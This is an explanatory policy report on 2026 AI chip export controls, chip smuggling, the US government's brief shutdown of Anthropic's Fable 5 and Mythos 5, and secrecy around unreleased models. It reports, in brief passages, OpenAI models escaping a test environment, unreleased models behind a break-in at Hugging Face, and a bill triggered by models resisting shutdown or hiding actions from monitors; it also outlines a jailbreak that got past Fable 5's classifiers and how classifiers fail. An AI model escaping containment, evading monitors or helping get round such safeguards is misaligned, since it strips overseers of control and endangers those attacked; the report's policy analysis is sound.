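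Chinese companies could also rent chips that they were not allowed to import. It was generally legal for the owner of a data centre in Malaysia to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese developer, as long as neither the owner nor its parent company was Chinese. In August, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the bureau had begun mapping these arrangements after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

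The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will supply more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one. A data centre that was already supplying that much has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence, whoever will use them, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company is in the United States.

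Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, these chips would take just over seven months to train Kimi K2.5 and about seven years to train GPT-5, based on Epoch's estimates of the computing each model used. The threshold could therefore prevent a Chinese company from training a very large model at one data centre, but not a smaller one. A company might also rent from several unconnected data centres, though training one model across them would be harder. The threshold would not stop companies from running models either, since 760 chips could hold dozens of copies of a top open-weight model.

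The rule restricts rentals indirectly, by regulating the supply and transfer of the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the government control remote access directly. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) listed it among upcoming legislation on 4 December. The paper also pointed out that Chinese companies could legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Export rules are poorly suited to this case because the chips would never leave the country.

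The new rule had some effects before its first licensing deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that some data centres with Chinese customers were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans.

### How many chips got through

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate their number from court cases, press reports, trade statistics and online advertisements. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

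Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most systematic estimate of how many chips have been smuggled to China, measured in H100 equivalents. Indictments and investigative reports alone account for nearly 300,000. Epoch's median estimate, which also allows for undetected smuggling, is 660,000, or about a third of China's total computing power. If Epoch's figure for legally acquired and Chinese-made chips is right, its 90 per cent range puts the smuggled share between about a fifth and more than half.

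Trade records provide a partly independent check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Prices are more revealing, because countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers.

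| Source | Period | Estimated smuggling to China |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25 | About $3 billion of servers, through Malaysia only |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | Restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts |

The last figure would be roughly a million chips if they were all H100s and their servers and cooling used about 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The figure comes partly from private data that SemiAnalysis, the firm behind *No Red Flags*, sells to customers, so outsiders can't fully check it.

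Two cases show why officials find it hard to track chips after a sale. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. In the other case, a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald calculates that these would need over 100 megawatts, when all of Thailand's data centres together had only a few hundred. This kind of check works because large clusters use so much electricity, so it would not help find copied model weights.

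Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power, but the figure is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how much computing power China has, or how China uses it, without more information from cloud companies.

### Did the controls slow China down?

The best evidence that the controls slowed China is that Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to get American chips. Few would pay smugglers or rent servers abroad if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the best Chinese AI chip, performed about 60 per cent as well as an H100. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Such complaints are more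 credible because Chinese companies have political reasons to praise Chinese chips, though developers may also exaggerate a shortage to excuse their own shortcomings.

Huawei's production also depended on foreign factories. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a stock of processors made by TSMC kept production going through 2024 and 2025, and output would have been much lower without it. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, also from SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei obtained the processors by getting around TSMC's weak checks on its customers. Stricter enforcement would therefore have slowed China more, at least for those two years.

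An older example supports the argument that export controls sped up China's switch to domestic chips. After the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer, its builders used a Chinese design instead. Flynn notes that TaihuLight became the world's fastest computer less than a year and a half later and kept the title for two years. The Chinese chip industry gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Intel.

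SemiAnalysis expected China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, to have enough capacity by the end of 2025 that processor production would no longer limit Huawei's output of AI chips. SMIC could process a conservatively estimated 45,000 wafers a month at the required level of technology, and making millions of Ascend processors a month would take at most 20,000 of them. However, this was a forecast of capacity, not a count of finished chips, and Huawei still needed enough high-bandwidth memory.

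Both effects can occur at once, as they may have after the 2007 controls. Smuggling weakens both, since it relieves the shortage of chips and takes customers from Chinese suppliers. The size of either effect is hard to estimate because China was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022 and would have kept doing so. The evidence that the controls reduced China's supply of computing power is stronger than the evidence that they caused its chip industry to catch up sooner. How much the smaller supply slowed Chinese AI is less clear, since the best Chinese models are only months behind.

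A shortage of chips in China does not stop Chinese models from spreading abroad. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the data centres that secure America's lead in chips and cloud services also give Chinese models a platform. Anyone with suitable chips can download the weights released by the Chinese company Moonshot and serve customers, so Moonshot does not need enough chips to serve every user itself.

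### A forecast from 2020

Flynn wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group, more than two years before the first AI chip controls. He predicted that controls on chipmaking equipment would probably be highly effective because the machines were rare, huge and extremely hard to copy. He expected controls on general-purpose AI software to fail and to hurt American research. He thought controlling chips before the equipment would mostly encourage China to make its own chips.

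The equipment forecast has held up fairly well. Huawei's reliance on TSMC suggests that China struggled to make enough advanced chips itself, and the Chinese processors that DeepSeek tested were well behind Nvidia's. But Flynn expected equipment controls to keep China dependent on foreign chips, and SMIC's growth suggests that this dependence is weakening, except perhaps for the most advanced chips. The effect of the equipment controls is also impossible to isolate, because the United States imposed them together with the chip controls in October 2022.

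Flynn considered whether China could smuggle chipmaking machines but said little about smuggling the chips themselves, which has since become one of the largest gaps in the controls. Chips are easier to smuggle and use because a server fits in a crate and runs without Nvidia's help, while a lithography machine fills a room and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running. This difference makes the argument for restricting equipment even stronger than Flynn presented it.

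His software forecast is harder to judge. By "general purpose AI software" he mostly meant free programming libraries, which the United States has not tried to control. He assumed that each trained system would do one narrow job, so he did not foresee a trained model that was both general and valuable enough for its owner to keep private. His reasoning still applies to such models. He thought export controls on software worked best when the developer also wanted to limit copying. Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep their weights private, whereas Moonshot wants people to download its models. The 2025 framework made the same distinction by covering closed weights and exempting open ones.

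## Government control of running AI models in 2026

AI companies restricted access to their strongest models before the US government did. In spring 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos only through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each company chose its own partners at first.

The companies needed these programmes because hacking ability comes with abilities that ordinary customers want. A model that can repair a large program has to find its flaws, and attackers look for the same flaws. Anthropic could not easily sell one ability without the other, so on 9 June it released two versions, Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model and that Mythos 5 has fewer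 safeguards.

### Sorting requests instead of people

Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block it if it looks like a harmful cyber task. Classifiers sometimes miss harmful requests and sometimes block innocent ones. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger than for any earlier model.

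A classifier with a wide margin blocks many harmless requests when a model has many ordinary uses. Suppose, for illustration, that customers send a million programming requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others will stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. When harmful requests are this rare, harmless ones will usually make up most of what a classifier blocks. Anthropic can be less strict with Glasswing partners because there are few enough of them to vet individually.

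Users can also jailbreak a model by wording a request so that it gets past the safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock only tasks inside the safety margin, some unlock one harmful task, and universal jailbreaks unlock a whole class of harmful tasks. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still thought somebody would probably find one eventually, so it kept customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks.

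### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, a week before the release of Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models. Officials would develop classified tests of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

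The order also aimed to spread access, giving officials 30 days to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain better cyber defences, including covered models where appropriate. The government therefore needed a way to tell defenders from attackers, because it wanted to get these models to defenders quickly while keeping them from attackers.

According to the order, nothing in its section on model releases authorises compulsory licensing of new AI models. This limits only what that section authorises. Another clause preserved agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

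Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, describes the system as voluntary in form but with substantial machinery behind it. A developer may struggle to predict whether its model will qualify, because the tests are classified and officials share the results only "as appropriate".

### The order of 12 June

Soon after the release of Fable 5, researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

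On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement took effect immediately and applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

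A company that hosts a model can usually estimate where a request comes from, but the letter restricted access by citizenship and permanent residency. Under the order, a French tourist in Boston could not use Fable 5, but an American living in Paris could. Business accounts make checking harder because the AI company may know which firm is paying but not who is using the model.

Even a good nationality check would make many mistakes at the scale of Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million foreigners tried to use a model and the check wrongly admitted one in a thousand, 200,000 would get in, and each could put the company in breach of the order.

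Law firms soon told companies to prepare for similar orders. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make it easier to block only the users covered by a future order, but companies would have to collect identity documents from users, most of whom want help with ordinary work.

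Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. If Anthropic had managed to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost it. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, pointed out in comments that Kahn reported that the administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China but had now barred the British from America's best models.

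### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown, the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter did not cover Fable 5, which stayed offline.

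The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back before Fable 5, which Anthropic had designed for the public. This order made administrative sense, though it looks backwards if the aim was to restrict the more dangerous product. Officials could approve a list of about a hundred organisations in two weeks, but could not have approved every member of the public who wanted to use Fable 5 in that time.

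The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organisations while Anthropic talked to the government about access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon had reported. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. An attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63 per cent. But repeated attempts might alert Anthropic, and it says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to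 help an attacker.

Anthropic could carry out a total ban within hours because every user depended on computers it controlled or on cloud companies it supplied. Restoring access for the first approved group took another two weeks because the government first had to decide whom to trust. Neither Anthropic nor the government solved the problem of checking nationality. In the end, named organisations got Mythos 5, and everyone else got Fable 5 with a stricter filter on what they could ask.

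Anthropic also promised the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It called for a voluntary industry-wide standard and for strong regulation that would apply equally to all leading developers. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors might worry about the government switching off the company's models again. Anthropic therefore had strong reasons to cooperate even where the law did not require it.

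### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic says Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept the public from using those abilities through Fable 5, and outsiders had got round one of them within days, so officials could reasonably fear that somebody would soon get further. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition.

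But the jailbreak's results were unremarkable. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. An attacker who wanted only these results could have used another model, including one from China.

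Anthropic ran these tests on its own behalf, but some outside experts agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University and an executive at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

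The dispute is hard to settle because the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's comparison shows that Fable 5 added little on the tasks in Amazon's report, but the government was worried about how much further a skilled attacker could have taken the same technique, which the comparison doesn't show. The government's letter gave no details, and Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that it had received only verbal evidence.

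In the earlier formula for the value of a restriction, s was close to 1 for the flaws in Amazon's report, because substitutes gave users nearly everything that Fable 5 did, so the ban prevented almost no harm. For the full abilities of Mythos 5, s was much lower, since even Kimi K3 failed the hardest ExploitBench attacks a month later. The case for restricting Mythos 5 was therefore much stronger than the case for shutting down Fable 5 over this one jailbreak.

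Anthropic has since proposed a common way to judge such cases, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They would score each jailbreak on four things:

- how much ability it adds beyond tools that are already widely available;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

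The June jailbreak would presumably score low on the first two criteria. It might score higher on effort because, by Anthropic's account, it consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The overall rating would depend on the weight given to each criterion. A company that wants to keep selling a model has an interest in giving the most weight to the first, while a government that fears future jailbreaks may care more about how easy this one was.

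The comparison with rival models also raised a question of fairness. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. A Just Security article said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and urged the Commerce Department to explain what it feared.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

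Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the Commerce Department might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous answers, or any use of it. Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. A control on weights alone would therefore affect only people such as Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might need some of them to repair its safeguards.

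A model's dangerous answers might also count as technology, which the export regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items. Instructions for building an attack program could meet that definition. However, the letter required a licence for the models themselves, and Mayer Brown points out that it did not identify any controlled item the models would help someone make or use.

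Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat a running model's reply as a "release" of the model's technology. Customers never see the weights, design or source code. In 2016, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one either.

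The government's best reply is based on distillation, which means training a similar model on Fable 5's answers. If a rival can do this with enough answers, then answering questions may gradually transfer the technology. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code, which a computer runs, to the source code that a programmer wrote. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code, so the possibility of extracting something valuable has not been enough on its own to make access an export.

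A rival needs thousands of answers to distil a model, so the danger of distillation would more easily justify limiting the number of requests or checking large customers than forbidding a foreigner to ask one question. The distillation argument also applies to every hosted model worth copying. If a court accepted it in full, the Commerce Department could require licences for most of the industry's foreign sales.

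The department's choice of legal grounds caused further difficulty. It cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet the order applied to citizens of every foreign country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says that using the military-intelligence provision to control every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, has no precedent.

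Sanctions law, which already restricts some cloud services to Russia, might not have worked any better for the government. The main sanctions statute bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would cover remote use directly and is still pending. Critics of the June order treat the bill as evidence that the Commerce Department did not already have power over remote use. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

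Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to strike down the order. The company had used Fable 5 to build and run its platform. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, quotes one of its lawyers in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) as saying that every company building on American AI still faces the threat of arbitrary disruption.

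No judge decided whether answering a prompt is an export. The order lasted 18 days, which left little time for a ruling, and a future order could end just as quickly. Model weights have been off the Bureau of Industry and Security's public control list since November, so the bureau would probably have to write a new rule or send another private letter to restrict another model.

### Trusted partners and the unpublished framework

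The government soon began to influence releases without issuing orders. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it was limiting access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the Trump administration's request. About 20 customers could use it at first. AsiaOne reported that the administration had approved these customers, but OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had shared their names with the government. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

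OpenAI was under no licence requirement to agree, but when it made the announcement, its chief rival's best models had been offline for two weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models, with no law or oversight.

In July the American broadcaster CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations could join Glasswing and Daybreak. Constantin, who summarises the report, says the administration did this through a government programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary", while CNBC's two unnamed sources said the government made the decisions. Executive Order 14409 allows for joint selection, so the two accounts may differ mainly over what happens when a company and the government disagree. Outsiders would learn more if a company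 openly rejected the government's choices and released its model anyway.

The administration finished its framework for reviewing models at the beginning of August. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but would not describe the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Staff from large technology companies discussed it at the White House the next day. On 9 September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described companies' uncertainty about the trusted-partner programme, which many of them badly wanted to join. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework.

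These arrangements have not kept the strongest American models from the public indefinitely. By 3 December Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2, the top-scoring model in Raschka's comparison. The review system seems to affect mainly who gets a model first and how long everyone else waits, though even a short head start can help defenders.

### The exemption for open-weight models

Three people familiar with the framework told Politico that it would not apply to open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight models were cheaper and less capable, and many came from China, where developers have little reason to submit to an American review.

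The exemption makes sense if officials want to concentrate on the most capable models, but a review before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 within three weeks of the order, but Moonshot could not do the same for copies that people had already downloaded.

Testers can review an open-weight model before its weights are released, at least when the developer offers a hosted version first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. The British and American testers could warn people about the model before then, but neither government could order a Chinese company to keep the weights private.

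By August, American officials and AI executives were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The United States could forbid American companies to use these models or host them in their data centres. This would remove one convenient source, but anyone abroad with a suitable server could still run a copy. Law-abiding American companies would lose access first, and the ban might not affect a foreign attacker.

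Beijing is much better placed to limit the supply, since it can tell Chinese developers not to publish their next models. But it did not stop Moonshot from releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. If China began holding back its strongest models, open models would probably fall further behind closed ones, though copies of the earlier models would remain available.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

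On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the government clearer emergency powers. This was days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models from running, cut off all users or suspend particular accounts. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order. It could also challenge the order in a federal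 appeals court within 60 days.

The bill offers companies more protection than Anthropic had in June. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, and Congress would receive a report on each order. The government would also need to establish that one of several kinds of incident had already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended behaviour that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage would count too.

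The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not have met this standard. Researchers got the model to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but the model did not escape anyone's control or cause any reported damage. So the bill would not replace export controls as a way to deal with feared misuse, and the Commerce Department could still send another letter.

The bill is written mainly for hosted models. It applies to companies that operate an AI system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop. The table assumes that a model meets this computing threshold.

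| Who is running the model | Would the bill apply? | What an order could stop |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer hosting its own model | Yes | All use of the model, if no copies exist elsewhere |
| A cloud company hosting a downloaded model | Only if it earns at least $500 million a year from the model | That company's service |
| A bank running a downloaded model for its own staff | Probably not, because it does not offer the model to others | Nothing |
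| A criminal group running a copy on one server | No | Nothing |

The computing test could exclude some capable open-weight models. On the assumptions used earlier for Chinese data centres, Kimi K2.5 took about 4 million hours on H100 chips to train, and GPT-5 took about 46 million. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour, that is roughly $10 million for Kimi K2.5 and $115 million for GPT-5. The totals would be higher if officials also counted experiments and failed training runs. Even so, a developer that learns to train a dangerous model cheaply could stay below the threshold.

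The bill requires the Secretary to update its definitions every year and to consider how developers make their weights available. A later rule might therefore cover more companies that publish or host open-weight models. It could require them to shut down their own services and remove the files from their websites, but the government would still have to find everyone who had already made a copy.

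## Secrecy about unreleased models and training methods

The government and company restrictions of 2026 mostly concerned publicly known models. A developer that holds a model back may be keeping up to four things secret: the model's existence, its abilities, how the developer made it, and its weights. A leak of one does not necessarily reveal the rest. A newspaper can reveal that a model exists without helping anyone use it. A thief who copies the weights gets most of the model's abilities but does not learn how to build the next one.

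| Secret | Who has to keep it | What can give it away |
|---|---|---|
| That a model exists | Everyone who trains, tests or uses it | Staff who talk; announcements; accidents |
| What it can do | Testers and internal users | Published results; outside evaluations |
| How the developer made it | The researchers, though few may know every step | Hints, job moves, spying, rivals' own research |
| The weights | Staff with access and those who guard the computers | Theft or deliberate release |

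A secret is harder to keep when more people know it, because any of them can reveal it. If each person has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, a group of 50 has a 95 per cent chance of keeping the secret for the year, a group of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance, and a group of 3,000 has a 5 per cent chance. Real leaks aren't independent, because a worry that many employees share can lead many of them to talk at once.

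### Models held back in 2026

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. The model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems by 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The model's existence therefore stayed secret for at most 24 days before OpenAI chose to reveal it.

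On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from the same model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they fall into 372 families of results and that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about one in eleven. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. OpenAI also released ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

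Rivals could learn a lot from this about what the model could do and how cheaply, but they could not ask it their own questions. OpenAI's independent mathematical advisers objected to this unequal access and asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. They warned of a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else in the field.

OpenAI had published results from unreleased models before. Its *First Proof submissions* presented proof attempts by an internal model in February, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* did the same in August with an early version of Astra, then the company's next major model. A company that shows off an unreleased model can attract staff, customers and investors. A government laboratory has much less reason to advertise, so a state could probably hide a model's existence more easily than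 these cases suggest.

Other disclosures were unplanned. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe that these models can be released safely. The sources are unnamed and "far more powerful" is imprecise, but the companies' published results support the general claim. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. Accidents can also expose unreleased models, as happened in July when such models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

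None of these disclosures gave the public access. Employees at both companies have debated keeping future models for internal use only, and some people want the companies to sell products based on them instead. Customers would then get some of the benefit, and published comparisons of open and closed models would understate the gap even more.

### How long a training method stays secret

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that o1 did better with more training and with more time to think. It did not publish the details of its training method and, partly to protect its lead, hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made distillation harder.

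DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model 69 days later and the finished model, R1, after 130 days, on 20 January 2025. On mathematics tests, R1 roughly matched the full version of o1, which had come out in December. DeepSeek published the weights and an account of its method, so what OpenAI had kept secret in September was available to anyone in January.

OpenAI may have kept its method to itself for much longer than the 130 days. Press reports described an OpenAI reasoning project called Q* in November 2023, 14 months before R1. If Q* led to o1, as later reports suggested, OpenAI had the essential idea for more than a year, and rivals caught up quickly only after they could see a working product.

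In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that the researchers credited new general-purpose techniques but did not share the details, and had no plans to release the model for months. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. In November, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which solved five of the six problems, as OpenAI's model had. The release came 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, almost exactly the same interval as for R1.

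The match is less impressive because the contest's problems and solutions had been public for four months. DeepSeek had trained its model to check its own proofs, and OpenAI may have done something quite different, so the interval shows how long DeepSeek took to reach a similar result, but not necessarily how long it took to discover OpenAI's method. Similarly, the gap of about two months between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't necessarily show how long Anthropic took to discover OpenAI's method, though it does suggest that neither company was far ahead.

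Independent discovery probably explains much of R1. DeepSeek had published R1's learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and Moonshot released a similar reasoning model on the same day as R1. Hints from OpenAI probably also helped. Researchers waste a lot of time on ideas that fail, so it helps to know that a rival has made one work. After the Olympiad result, an OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that the team had raised the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, with surprising gains. A competitor could not reproduce the method from that remark, but could use it to decide where to direct its computing power.

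Job moves seem less important in DeepSeek's case. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University found in 2025 that more than half of its researchers had never studied or worked outside China. Moves between American companies are harder to rule out, because California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and researchers who change jobs remember what worked at the last one.

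### Leaks and suspected spying

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia after the company found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room* (Compton and Casiano, 2026) reports that executives used the room for confidential talks about research and product plans. Prosecutors allege that the engineer had communicated with a Saudi royal, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026) says it was unclear whether the device had collected anything. If the allegations are true, someone thought the company's conversations were valuable enough to commit a serious crime to record them.

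The same month, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. The researchers deny wrongdoing. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that one of them said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence.

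Outside evaluators need to know how a model works to judge whether it is safe, but sharing that information with them increases the number of people who could reveal it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. That control could also let the companies keep embarrassing safety findings from the public.

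### Who could steal the weights

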